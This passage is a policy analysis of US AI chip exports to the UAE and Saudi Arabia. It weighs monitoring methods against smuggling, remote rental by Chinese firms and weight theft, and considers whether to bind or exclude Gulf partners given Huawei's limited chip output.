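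Chavez expected US chip licenses for the Gulf to bar Chinese personnel and Chinese technology. A ban on Chinese staff would keep out the most obvious recruits, but it would not stop a Jordanian or Indian engineer from working at Humain for three years and then taking a better-paid job with Huawei. US rules treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner as an export to that person's country, but they focus on how to design and make chips. Most knowledge of how to run chips is uncontrolled or already public.

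China also has less to learn from the campuses than their size suggests. Its companies already train models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, and DeepSeek has published detailed accounts of how it trains its own. Chinese companies can't easily learn elsewhere how to run very large numbers of the newest Nvidia racks, but that knowledge is of limited use to a company that can't buy them. Know-how has also moved from China to the Gulf, as when the Chinese company MiniMax built humain-m3 for Humain.

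## What could monitoring detect?

Monitoring could show within days that many chips had been removed from a Gulf campus, and even a modest inspection would probably reveal if 1 percent were missing. Monitoring is much less likely to catch a Chinese company that rents computing time through a convincing front, or a careful thief who copies a model's weights. Most of the useful tools already exist, but the published US rules require few of them in the UAE, and outsiders must rely mostly on G42's own statements about which ones it uses.

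### Shipping records

Shipping a chip to a data center produces invoices, air waybills and warehouse receipts. An auditor can use these records to trace a sample of serial numbers from the manufacturer to the data hall. BIS, the exporter or a private firm could do this, although finding a problem might take weeks. The records cover the journey, which is when most known smuggling took place. But smugglers can forge documents and hide behind obscure companies, so *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) rates the method's effectiveness as low.

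Records are more useful as a baseline, because an inspector can't notice a missing chip without a list of the chips that should be there. BIS can draw on license applications and export filings, but Avellar and Grunewald point out that these show the total shipped, not what a site holds now. G42's suppliers have not needed to apply for licenses since July 2026, so BIS has lost one of those sources. The other source, US export filings, doesn't cover servers that go straight from a factory in Taiwan to Abu Dhabi.

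BIS could ask the suppliers for their records, which they must keep for five years. It could also ask G42 for an inventory. Foreign data centers in BIS's Validated End User program, which approves sites in advance, must keep inventory logs and report twice a year, but the July rule did not extend this duty to G42.

### Counting chips on site

An inspector goes to the data center and compares the serial numbers there with the list. Suppose a campus has 100,000 chips, 1 percent of them are missing, and the inspector checks 300 at random. Each check has a 99 percent chance of landing on a chip that is present, so the chance of finding all 300 in place is:

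0.99^300 ≈ 0.05

If 1 percent of the chips are missing, an inspector who checks 300 at random has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing chip. If only 0.1 percent are missing, the chance falls to about 26 percent, and it takes about 3,000 checks to get back to 95 percent. The size of the campus hardly affects these odds, so 300 checks would work almost as well on a million chips.

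This calculation assumes that the list is complete, that the inspector chooses the sample and can tell a real chip from a fake, and that nobody moves chips during the visit to fill gaps. Even then, missing chips don't prove smuggling. Chips fail and go back to the manufacturer, so if 100 out of 100,000 are absent, they may all have been returned.

Inspectors also have to spread their checks across the site. Nvidia's GB300 chips come in racks of 72, and a thief would probably take whole racks. If 14 of the campus's roughly 1,390 racks were missing, an inspector who saved time by examining every chip in five racks would check 360 chips but have only a 5 percent chance of picking a missing rack. Counting all the racks would be quicker and would reveal the loss, unless someone had replaced the missing racks with dummies.

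Smugglers have reportedly tried to deceive inspectors. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors say the defendants set up non-working replicas of servers with the manufacturer's labels and serial numbers, according to Avellar and Grunewald. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's local law firm. An inspector therefore needs to know who the hosts are and confirm that the machines work. In Nvidia's big racks, the chips sit under cooling plates, so it is easier to check each chip's identity electronically than to read its label.

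At five minutes each, 300 checks would take one person 25 hours, and 3,000 would take more than six working weeks. BIS has an Export Control Officer "presence" in the UAE, according to the Federal Register, which doesn't give the number of officers. In 2024 BIS had only about a dozen such officers worldwide, and they also had to check on other goods, such as aircraft parts. One officer could do the smaller inspection in Abu Dhabi in a week, but could not regularly do the larger one at several sites.

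The Trump administration has asked for $450 million for BIS in the 2027 fiscal year. Avellar and Grunewald think even this would leave the agency short of resources. They propose that private auditors do much of the work, but BIS does not yet have a system for accrediting them.

Inspections are also slow to reveal missing chips. If an inspector comes once a year, a missing rack will have been gone for six months on average before anyone notices. With advance notice, the operator can hide the loss by borrowing chips from another site. Peng Xiao promised the CIA's Jonny Gannon that Americans could inspect the data centers, but whether they may arrive unannounced is not publicly known.

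In one cheaper version, an auditor in Washington could direct an employee with a camera through the hall and choose which racks to open, although the operator might stage the scene or fake the video with AI. In another, BIS could name a few serial numbers and demand that the operator send those chips back at short notice. Examiners would then have the actual chips, which are very hard to fake. Avellar and Grunewald rate this second method as highly effective, but nobody uses it to enforce export controls yet.

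### Timing a chip's reply

A chip can also help show where it is. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains one popular method, which uses "landmark" servers in known places. A server sends the chip a signal and measures how long the chip takes to reply with proof of its identity, made with a secret key stored inside it.

Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond. If a landmark server in Abu Dhabi gets a reply within 5 milliseconds, the signal had time to go at most 1,500 kilometers there and back:

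300 × 5 ÷ 2 = 750 kilometers

The nearest part of China is about 2,400 kilometers from Abu Dhabi, so a chip there would take at least 16 milliseconds to reply to a server in Abu Dhabi. A reply within 5 milliseconds therefore rules out China. It places the chip within 750 kilometers of the server, an area that also includes Qatar, Bahrain and part of southern Iran. A server on the campus could narrow the area to a few kilometers.

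A slow reply proves much less, because a busy network might have delayed it. The server can send many signals and use the fastest reply. It could repeat the test every hour, so a chip that was unplugged and removed would soon fail to respond. The operator would have to explain the missing reply, and inspectors could visit if the explanation was poor. Nvidia, BIS or a contractor could run the servers.

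*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), estimated that a software-only version of the method would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), which cites the IAPS report, estimates that the network would need several dozen servers and rates the software version as feasible in the near term. Versions built into the hardware to resist tampering would need more research. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) reports that developers have already demonstrated timing checks on Nvidia's H100s.

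A chip in a crate can't respond to a timing check, so these checks are little help during shipping and storage. This matters in Abu Dhabi, where G42 may stockpile chips before its exemption expires in April 2027. BIS could ask G42 to switch on each chip soon after delivery, or to let inspectors count the crates.

Somebody who holds the chip might also extract its secret key. A computer in Abu Dhabi could then use the key to answer location checks for a chip in Shenzhen, and the delay would match the Abu Dhabi location. Extracting thousands of keys would be a lot of work, so this weakness probably matters more for a few valuable chips than for a whole data hall. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose recognizing each chip by its physical quirks instead of a key. Their method re-identified chips with up to 100 percent accuracy, but only in small tests.

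### Nvidia's software

Nvidia already offers most of the parts of such a system, although it built them for maintenance. Its Fleet Intelligence software became generally available for free in May 2026, according to Converge Digest (2026). A small program on each server reports temperature, errors and power use to a service that Nvidia hosts. Nvidia says the software can also confirm every day that each chip is genuine and that nobody has tampered with its setup. This check works on the generation that includes the GB300 and on the newer Vera Rubin, but not on older chips like the H100.

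The tool can roughly locate a chip from the time it takes to communicate with Nvidia's servers, according to TechInformed, which cites Reuters. But customers choose whether to install it, so a smuggler would leave it off. Nvidia says the data is "customer managed" and that its chips have no hardware tracking or kill switches. The tool could warn an honest data center owner about dishonest employees, but the owner wouldn't have to tell Washington.

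Nvidia has been reluctant to present the software as a way to stop smuggling. When MIT Technology Review asked about this in October 2026, the company replied that governments and the media had found "insignificant diversion" of its products, according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026). That reply is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimate that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's AI computing power by the end of 2025.

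Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman, told the magazine that Nvidia's representatives had privately said of location checks, "yeah, of course we can do this", but never put it in writing. Nvidia didn't respond to requests to confirm this, but the demonstrations on H100s make Foster's account believable. Nvidia would have commercial reasons to resist location checks, since foreign buyers may not want chips that report to an American server.

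### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would give the Commerce Department a year after the bill becomes law to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips that go abroad. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes this requirement from the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. Exporters would also have to tell BIS if the mechanism failed to confirm that a chip was where it should be, or if somebody tampered with it. The bill would apply whether or not BIS had licensed the shipment, so it would cover new chips for G42.

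The bill doesn't require timing checks. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), an earlier text, also allows periodic audits, or certificates from an American company that keeps continuous and secure control of the chips. OpenAI or Microsoft might therefore vouch for its own chips in Abu Dhabi, but G42 could not, because it isn't American. Rehman, who says she has no legal training, points out that the audits need only be "periodic", so an operator might know when to expect them.

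The one-year deadline is twice as long as the one in the original bill of May 2025. If Congress passed the act this month, the requirement might not take effect until December 2027, and G42 could import many chips before then. The text Rehman quotes covers chips when they are exported or change hands, so it probably wouldn't apply to chips already installed.

The bill had not become law by early December 2026, but its chances had improved. In July, senators planned to add it to the annual defense bill along with two other measures on China's access to chips, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026). On December 3, Senate Banking Committee Chairman Tim Scott signaled support for the chip bills that committee members want in the final package, according to *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026). Foster plans a stricter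 bill next year that would require a chip to have a valid license before it could connect.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. The demonstrations make it hard to call the basic method infeasible, though nobody seems to have tried it on hundreds of thousands of chips in a hostile setting. A more serious objection, from the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, is that location features could give hackers a new way into the systems that use the chips. Supporters answer that the bill doesn't require a kill switch or anything else that would impair a chip, as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* explains. That addresses the fear that Washington could switch off a customer's chips, but any added software can still have bugs.

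### Who is renting, and what they run

All the checks described so far would miss a Chinese company that rents chips remotely, because every chip would be in its rack and responding on time. To detect such a customer, the operator has to look at who is renting the chips.

Customer due diligence starts before the contract. The operator asks who the customer is, who owns it and what it wants the chips for, then compares the answers with company registers and other public records. Specialized software can search these records for links to Chinese parents or to companies on the US Entity List. Due diligence takes a few hours or days. Avellar and Grunewald rate it as moderately effective but warn that it only screens customers at the start and can't detect what they do later. An outside auditor could check that the operator asked the right questions.

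Such checks rarely expose a well-prepared front company, but comparing the order with the customer's business may help. If a 40-person software firm in Dubai rented 2,000 chips at $3 an hour each, it would spend more than $4 million a month, and a careful salesperson would ask where the money came from. A front posing as a drug company or a national AI project could explain such an order more easily.

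Once the customer starts work, usage records show how many chips each account uses and for how long. An auditor could add these up to see whether a Chinese customer had exceeded the limit in the November 2026 rule, about 200 GB300s. The records also suggest the type of work, because a chatbot's load rises and falls over the day, while a large training run keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks. An operator could notice a training run like this within hours.

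It would still not know who was behind the account. Engineers in Beijing can log in through a server in Dubai, and a customer can encrypt its data. Protecting model weights could also make monitoring harder, because the sealed computing that would stop G42 from reading OpenAI's model could stop it from seeing what a front company was training.

Governments might one day require chips to count their own calculations, which would make usage records harder to falsify. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes this as the most technically ambitious monitoring proposal, but the counts wouldn't identify the customer either. A patient front company that rents 190 chips from each of several operators would probably evade all the monitoring described here.

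### Stolen weights, and people who talk

OpenAI or Microsoft, which control the software, would have to watch for theft of model weights, rather than G42 or BIS. Access logs record which account opened the files and when. If an engineer who normally repairs network faults suddenly copied a whole model, an automatic alert could go off within minutes. But a hacker with an administrator's password might delete the log entry, so the developer should copy each entry straight to a separate system in another country.

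The developer can also compare the volume of data leaving the site with the volume of answers sent to customers. This would quickly reveal someone who copied out a one-terabyte model in an afternoon, but slower theft would be harder to detect. If the site sent out a terabyte of answers a day, copying the model over 100 days would raise outgoing traffic by only 1 percent. Neither method would detect someone carrying the model out on a drive.

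Leaked know-how is even harder to detect. A company can log which documents an engineer opened, but it can't know what she tells a new employer.

Some leaks will be discovered only because someone reveals them or an intelligence agency intercepts communications about them. In May 2026 the Senate unanimously passed a bill to reward people who tell BIS about illegal chip exports (Office of Senator Warner, *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*, 2026). A reward could well persuade a clerk at a Singapore trading company to report. It may work less well on G42 employees in Abu Dhabi, who would be accusing a company that the UAE's national security adviser controls, though American staff at the site would have less to fear.

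### G42's own system

G42 says it keeps its servers physically separate from the cameras and cooling systems and does not let Chinese nationals work in its data centers, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025). It also says it screens customers and watches for changes in computing use that could mean somebody is training a dangerously large model. If these controls work as described, they cover the most obvious front companies and a lot of employee misconduct.

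G42 calls the secure part of its operation the Regulated Technology Environment. It says it developed this with guidance from the US and Emirati governments and based it on American cybersecurity standards. The company keeps logs, screens staff and separates regulated chips from the rest.

In February 2026 G42 announced a further system, the Assurance Compute Framework, which would continuously show where its American chips are, who controls them and what they are doing. G42 also wants to use cryptography to track how much computing its clusters do, including through "token-level tracking". It didn't explain whether "token" meant a piece of text that a model processes or a digital certificate. According to MEXC, Jacob Helberg of the State Department told Congress that the framework could give American policymakers "total transparency".

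That would be far more than BIS gets from most chip buyers, but the announcement only described an intention. G42 doesn't seem to have confirmed since then that the system is running, or said whether US officials would see the raw data or only a summary.

Senate Banking Democrats object that G42 can write standards that help it buy more chips, rather than ones that keep chips from US adversaries. Talal Al Kaissi, the chief executive of G42's cloud subsidiary Core42, defended the July rule, calling some of the commentary on it inaccurate and arguing that the UAE's higher export status would strengthen AI security (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). This doesn't answer the senators' objection. G42's claim that Washington helped to design the secure environment is a better answer, but Washington has not published what it asked for.

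The senators are right about the conflict of interest, though G42's system could still be valuable. G42 has every reason to catch a technician who steals chips or a customer who lies to it, and nobody is better placed to do so. The system provides much weaker evidence of G42's own conduct, because its managers could leave a customer or a rack out of the data they send. US officials could check for omissions by comparing the data with Nvidia's sales records, running their own timing checks and inspecting a few racks without warning.

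### What US rules require, and what is known to happen

None of the tools in the table would reliably detect a leak of know-how.

| Tool | Missing chips | Rented computing time | Stolen weights | Do published US rules require it in the UAE? | Is anyone known to do it there? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shipping records | Some cases | No | No | Suppliers must keep records | Unclear who checks them |
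| Random inspections | Yes, if unannounced | No | No | No | G42 promised access; no results are public |
| Timing checks | Yes, once chips are running | No | No | No, but the Chip Security Act might | G42 plans to verify locations |
| Customer due diligence | Some false buyers | Open Chinese customers, few good fronts | No | BIS expects it under the November rule | G42 says it does |
| Usage records | No | Large training runs, but not who is behind them | No | No | G42 says it does |
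| Access logs and outgoing traffic | No | No | Quick or careless thefts | No | OpenAI and Microsoft have given few details |

The US may require more than the table's fifth column shows, because the conditions on the chips approved in November 2025 are unpublished and could include inspections or monthly inventories. The Middle East Institute urged the Commerce Department to publish the conditions so that suppliers and data center operators would know what to build.

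Saudi Arabia could end up with stricter monitoring than the UAE, because BIS could make timing checks and surprise inspections a condition of Humain's next license. BIS could most easily ask G42 for the same measures before April 2027, when the company will want its exemption renewed.

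## Is it safer to bind Gulf partners or to shut them out?

The US would probably be safer selling chips to Gulf companies in stages, holding back each batch until the buyer meets specific conditions, than selling freely or refusing altogether. Huawei can't make enough chips to fill a campus like Abu Dhabi's, so the US can bargain hard. G42 made its biggest known concessions while it was waiting for American chips. But selling in stages works only if Washington is willing to stop shipments, and its recent record gives good reason to doubt that it is.

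### The case for binding

The Biden administration assumed that foreign governments would put up with a lot of procedure to get the best technology. As CSIS describes the theory, the US could therefore offer computing power "with strings attached" and regain influence where it was losing ground. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo reportedly warned the Emiratis, "one strike and you're out". That threat works only on a customer who wants more shipments, because a country that the US has already refused has no US shipments to lose by turning to China.

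Microsoft's deal with G42 is similar and puts American staff inside G42's buildings. If Huawei had supplied the campus instead, no Americans would be there to observe it. Monitoring would probably not detect a Chinese customer using a good front company, but the US would still learn more than it could about a data center it had no part in.

Some Emirati officials describe the relationship the same way. "We put all our eggs in one basket working with the U.S.," a government strategist told the CSIS researchers.

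The Trump administration has based its case more on competition from Huawei. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister said a national AI project would run on Huawei's Ascend chips. The next day David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, cited the speech to justify repealing Biden's limits on chip exports, according to Fortune (2025). He and his allies in the administration believed China was close behind and would supply anyone the US turned away.

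The American Security Project, a Washington think tank, argues that broad US controls had already begun to cede influence over AI in the Middle East to China. It warns that Beijing could use Chinese systems in the Gulf for surveillance. An analysis from the Council on Foreign Relations argues that a large American market share might deny Chinese chipmakers the scale they need to compete, but warns that more exports also mean more chances for smuggling and for misuse by authoritarian governments.

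Supporters hope to repeat the Gulf deals elsewhere, and the Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) calls the November 2025 approvals a blueprint that could connect the rest of the Gulf, East Africa and South Asia to American AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called fears about the Gulf partners "naïve" and said the benefits of closer alignment outweighed the risks, according to RUSI's *Silicon Sandstorms*. OpenAI has a commercial interest in that alignment, since it will be the main user of Stargate UAE and has Emirati investors.

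By July 2026 the administration was also treating chips as a reward. When the Commerce Department lifted most license requirements for the UAE, it cited decades of joint work against Iran and more than $1 trillion of Emirati investments in the US (Freifeld, 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*). Those are good reasons to value an ally, but they have little to do with whether its data centers are secure.

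### The case for shutting them out

Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks people in Washington greatly overrate Huawei. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire (2025) argued that Huawei's chips can't replace Nvidia's for large-scale AI work, and that the US should keep, and perhaps tighten, its export controls. He made a similar case in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, an interview prompted by Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang's remark that China was "nanoseconds behind" in chipmaking.

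McGuire was writing about export controls in general, but his argument also applies to the Gulf. If China has no comparable chips to sell, an Emirati threat to buy from Huawei is mostly a bluff, and the US doesn't need to make concessions to prevent such a purchase.

Republicans and Democrats in Congress have objected to the sales for different reasons. Republicans warned in 2024 that China could obtain American technology through the UAE. Senate Democrats complained in 2025 that the Gulf deals would deprive "American AI developers of highly sought-after chips needed here", according to CEPA, another Washington think tank. The Democrats' objection would hold even if nothing leaked, because it concerns the supply of chips in the US. Just Security reported in 2025 that an unnamed US official had acknowledged the G42 deal could put the world's most powerful training site in the UAE by 2029.

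Opponents also worry that sales are hard to undo. If the Emirati leadership changes its mind about China or falls out with the US, the US can stop further shipments but can't retrieve the chips it has already sent. Leber (2025), a political scientist at Tulane University, argued that for now no amount of American investment or shared technology would make the Gulf states turn away from China. He asked how much critical infrastructure the US could risk putting on "a geopolitical fault line". Iranian missiles and drones have since hit data centers in the UAE and Bahrain.

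The UAE's help in that war has not settled doubts about its data center security. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, called the country a great partner on Iran, but said "that doesn't necessarily mean they've demonstrated the capability to keep a data center secure", according to The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war* (2026).

Shutting out the Gulf has drawbacks that its supporters tend to overlook. A Gulf company without its own chips could still rent American ones in another country, so a ban would not cut it off from AI. The US would also lose most of its influence over whatever the company built with other suppliers.

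### Selling in stages

Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025), of the Carnegie Endowment, took a middle position as the first Trump deals came out. In *How to Gauge Whether Trump's AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries Are Any Good*, they argued that the US should sell chips to the Gulf, but in limited numbers and in return for firm commitments. They thought tens of thousands of chips over two or three years would be a manageable risk, but that more than about 400,000 H100-equivalents for Saudi or Emirati companies within two years would put those companies on track to build some of the world's leading data centers.

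At their rate of 2.5 H100s for each new Nvidia chip, the 35,000 chips that G42 could buy under the November 2025 approval come to 87,500 H100-equivalents, well below the danger line. G42's reported share of the preliminary deal, 100,000 chips a year, would cross it within two years:

100,000 × 2 × 2.5 = 500,000

The line would probably be higher today, because the largest data centers have grown since May 2025. But under the July 2026 rule there is no limit on numbers.

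The two researchers also wanted the US to divide the chips among competing companies, so that no single state-backed firm controlled most of them. If a few companies did get large shipments, the researchers preferred that these be American firms' subsidiaries or joint ventures with them. Buyers would have to cut their financial ties to China, remove Chinese equipment, report regularly on where the chips were, and get US permission before passing any on. Host governments would back these promises with legal guarantees.

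They would have barred Chinese companies from using foreign clouds to train advanced models or do military or intelligence work, but allowed other uses, since these keep the companies dependent on those clouds. The US rule of November 2026 is somewhat similar, but it sets its limit by the amount of computing power and exempts only recommendation software.

In return for chips, they mainly wanted the Gulf states to restrict their investments in Chinese AI and semiconductors. American investors already face such limits, so without similar ones Gulf funds could make investments that Americans can't while also receiving American technology. The US could also ask for an end to Gulf military exercises with China. They warned against accepting investment pledges instead, because these often include projects already under way.

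In a second article that month, *Don't Offshore American AI to the Middle East* (2025), the pair argued that the US should not come to depend on the Gulf for AI as it once did for oil.

Others have proposed versions of the same approach. *The UAE's Trump-Era AI Strategy* (Adamson, 2025) suggested listing specific security requirements that the UAE could meet to earn a better export status, with customer checks and staff vetting as a minimum for every shipment. The CSIS researchers favored supporting Microsoft-run projects while staying wary of G42's wider plans. Lawfare proposed using Gulf money to help American cloud companies expand in poorer countries, where Beijing spends more on AI infrastructure than Washington does.

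All these proposals depend on the US having something that the buyer badly wants and can't get elsewhere.

### Could Huawei fill the gap?

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, against 5.9 million for Nvidia. Huawei's chips are much weaker, so its output comes to about 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4 percent of Nvidia's 23 million. At the top of Epoch AI's range, the figure is 6 percent.

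The table compares that output with what Gulf companies might want, again counting each new Nvidia chip as 2.5 H100s.

| Quantity | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Nvidia's output in 2026 | about 23 million |
| 500,000 Nvidia chips, the UAE's annual figure in the preliminary 2025 deal | about 1.25 million |
| Huawei's output in 2026 | about 880,000 |
| 100,000 Nvidia chips, G42's annual share of that deal | about 250,000 |
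| 35,000 Nvidia chips, approved for G42 in November 2025 | about 87,500 |
| 2,008 Huawei chips, offered to Egypt in 2026 | about 1,000 |

Huawei could not replace the planned American shipments to the UAE even if it sent the country every chip it made. It could replace the 35,000 chips approved for G42 by giving up about a tenth of its output, or roughly 150,000 of its own chips. Huawei is therefore not a credible alternative for a five-gigawatt campus, but it is a more credible one for shipments of the size the US had actually approved before July 2026. These figures overstate Huawei's ability to compete, because its software is less mature and customers get less out of each chip.

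Huawei would have to take those chips from Chinese customers who already can't get enough. It recently raised the price of its 950DT chip by 60 percent, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). DeepSeek alone plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs in Inner Mongolia, half of the 320,000 that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make this year. DeepSeek and other leading Chinese developers still train their models largely on Nvidia chips.

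The main bottleneck in Huawei's chip output is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory stacked next to a chip's processor. Huawei stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory in 2024 and 2025, and Epoch AI assumes that it will use up the stockpile in 2026. With only Chinese-made memory, Huawei's output might stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026), a summary of the research, forecasts that Huawei will remain about four years behind until 2030.

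This undercuts the argument that American restrictions help Huawei by sending it customers, because Huawei already can't supply all its buyers at home. The Washington Examiner's *America's sanctions are now China's Huawei sales pitch* (2026) makes a good case that a replacement only has to meet one buyer's immediate needs, and that the money and experience then improve it. Foreign customers would matter more to Huawei once China makes enough memory, perhaps near the end of the decade.

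For now, Huawei seems to want a few prominent foreign customers. In 2025 it offered the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Thailand a few thousand older chips, as well as remote access to a better system in China that it couldn't spare for export, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Advisor Perspectives (2025). The offers had not led to a deal by the time of that report, and The Jerusalem Post reported that parties in the UAE had shown no interest.

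In August 2026 Huawei bid to build data centers for the Egyptian government with 2,008 chips, some of them from its newest line. The deal, if completed, would be the first confirmed export of these chips, according to The Next Web's *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, and Washington is scrambling*. The bid included software to recognize people and vehicles and match them against a national database. Some governments may want such software more than fast chips, and an American supplier might refuse to provide it.

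A Gulf government could therefore use Huawei chips for a police or ministry system, where a few thousand are enough, but not to become a world center for AI, which is what the UAE and Saudi Arabia say they want.

### What governments did when refused and when supplied

G42 announced its break with Chinese hardware within two months of the October 2023 license requirement. In this case, withholding chips pushed an Emirati company toward the US. But Washington was also offering G42 a way to get the chips, so the episode is evidence for hard bargaining rather than for a permanent ban, which nobody has tried in the Gulf.

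In early 2025, with Biden's chip caps due to take effect in May, the UAE kept its options open with both China and the US. In February, 140 senior Emirati officials visited China to discuss investment, including in new technologies, according to Adamson. In March, Sheikh Tahnoon dined with Trump in Washington, and the White House then announced $1.4 trillion of Emirati investment in the US over ten years. An Emirati assistant minister had said a few months earlier that other countries were trying to learn from the "UAE model" of dealing with both powers.

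There has been less time to see how Gulf governments behave once they have the chips. Only a first batch of chips had reached G42 before July 2026, and Humain received at least some of its own in December 2025, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026). Neither company is known to have bought Huawei equipment since. But an Abu Dhabi state fund bought shares in the Chinese developer MiniMax two months after the November 2025 approvals, and Humain later hired MiniMax to build an Arabic model.

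The Gulf companies seem to have kept the specific promise the US cared most about, to avoid Huawei hardware, while continuing nearly all their other dealings with China. Leber was right that chips wouldn't make these countries turn away from China, but they don't need to turn away as long as China stays out of the data centers. US negotiators should ask for exactly what they want, in writing, because general goodwill has not made Gulf investors avoid Chinese AI.

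Gulf investors are also looking outside the United States and China. MGX has put more money into a Paris data center linked to the French developer Mistral, and Saudi Aramco has invested in a French quantum computing company.

Egypt and Malaysia are useful comparisons outside the Gulf. Egypt has needed US permission for AI chips since 2023, and American companies mostly ignored the country, which gave Huawei an opening, as supporters of binding would predict. The State Department asked Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft about a rival bid only after Huawei had made its own. The offer of American technology worked, and the big technology deal went to the United States after China's president, Xi Jinping, visited Cairo in September 2026, according to Lee (2026), in *Xi Came to Cairo. The Big Tech Deal Went to Washington*.

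Malaysia fits the theory less well, because access to American chips evidently did not end its interest in Chinese ones. It could import Nvidia chips fairly freely until November 2026, yet in September it was considering Huawei chips for a government AI system, attracted by steep discounts, according to Semafor's *Malaysia eyes Huawei chips despite US warnings* (2026). Sacks's original example was also weak. The Malaysian deputy minister's office soon retracted her remarks about Huawei, and Huawei told Fortune it had sold no Ascend chips in the country.

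Washington can also discourage purchases from Huawei without selling anything itself. It has warned that using certain Huawei AI chips without US approval can bring legal penalties. Some Trump officials thought this warning led Malaysia to back away from Huawei's chips in 2025, according to The Next Web's *Malaysia weighs Huawei chips for sovereign AI, Bloomberg reports*, although Malaysia's renewed interest suggests the effect did not last.

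### Does US leverage survive delivery?

Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy call the threat to stop future licenses Washington's strongest tool, and say AI chips last three to five years before they need replacing. But a cutoff would take years to have its full effect, because chips already installed would keep running. Suppose G42 installed 100,000 chips at the start of each year from 2026 to 2028, each chip lasted four years, and the US stopped all sales at the end of 2028. All 300,000 chips would still be running through 2029, then 200,000 in 2030, 100,000 in 2031 and none in 2032. A Chinese customer with access to the campus could do a great deal of training in that time.

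The cut-off would hurt G42's business sooner than that. Epoch AI reports Nvidia's claim that its new Rubin chips do 5.4 times as much work per megawatt as the generation that includes the GB300. If that is right, a site that couldn't buy Rubin chips would do less than a fifth of the work of a rival that used them with the same power supply. Cheap Gulf electricity would offset some of the loss, but customers who train the largest models would probably leave.

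The US also has some leverage through software and spare parts. If it cut off updates, Nvidia's chips would keep running on the programs already installed, but engineers would find it harder to run new models and fix security holes. The US could also block replacements for broken parts, though a large operator could keep most of a site going for years by stripping some racks to repair others.

The American companies on the campus could apply pressure fastest. OpenAI could delete its models from Stargate UAE and send its engineers home within days, leaving G42 with an expensive building and no main customer. But this would hurt OpenAI's business and anger its investors, so the company would be unlikely to do it unless the US government insisted.

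Gulf governments can also retaliate. They could freeze payments to American projects, reopen talks with Chinese suppliers or try to seize the chips, as Just Security pointed out in 2025. Emirati funds own part of OpenAI, and MGX has 15 percent of TikTok's American business, according to Senate Banking Democrats. As the campus fills up, more American companies will have valuable equipment there and will urge Washington not to provoke the hosts. The US military also uses bases in the region. But the Gulf states rely on American protection from Iran, which probably matters more to them than any shipment of chips.

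The US has the most leverage over a buyer before a chip delivery, but it keeps some as long as the buyer wants to grow, as G42 will for years. The worst arrangement for the US would be to let G42 import as many chips as it can before negotiating, which is close to what the July 2026 rule allows.

### Would Washington enforce its terms?

The US showed it can be strict with G42 when it held back chips until the company dropped Huawei. Even under Trump, officials were slow to issue licenses at first.

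But Washington has also used its leverage for other purposes. The Commerce Department reportedly approved chips in November 2025 only after pressing the UAE to deliver on its investment pledges, according to Just Security's 2026 article. The July rule rewarded help in the Iran war, and the article found no new Emirati security commitments or visible concessions on China in return, only a reported promise of American ownership for G42. If the UAE can earn chips through investment and military help, it has less reason to fear losing them over a lapse in data center security.

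The article also warned that the July rule removed limits on Chinese remote access to Emirati data centers, because those limits had been part of export licenses. The November rule restored a limit for large Chinese customers. This suggests the administration can close a gap when it wants to, though the fix took four months and came during a scandal over Nvidia's sales in Southeast Asia.

Enforcement was slow in that scandal. US agencies said they had begun investigating Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company, in 2024, according to a CNBC headline in a Council on Foreign Relations list of McGuire's media appearances. They put it on the Entity List only in November 2026. A House committee said the US had approved sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China in six months, according to a Reuters story on the same list. Those chips are presumably weaker than the ones going to Abu Dhabi, but a government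 that approves sales to China on that scale would find it awkward to punish a close ally over a few thousand missing chips.

### The World Liberty Financial dispute

Trump's family also has a financial tie to Sheikh Tahnoon, who controls G42. Trump and his sons launched the cryptocurrency company World Liberty Financial in 2024 with Steve Witkoff, now the president's Middle East envoy, and Witkoff's sons. Four days before Trump's inauguration in January 2025, a company linked to Sheikh Tahnoon agreed to pay $500 million for a 49 percent stake in World Liberty. Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee, relying on press reports, say that at least $187 million went to Trump family entities up front and at least $31 million to the Witkoffs.

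G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, and its general counsel then joined World Liberty's board. Another G42 executive became World Liberty's chief strategic adviser while keeping his job at G42.

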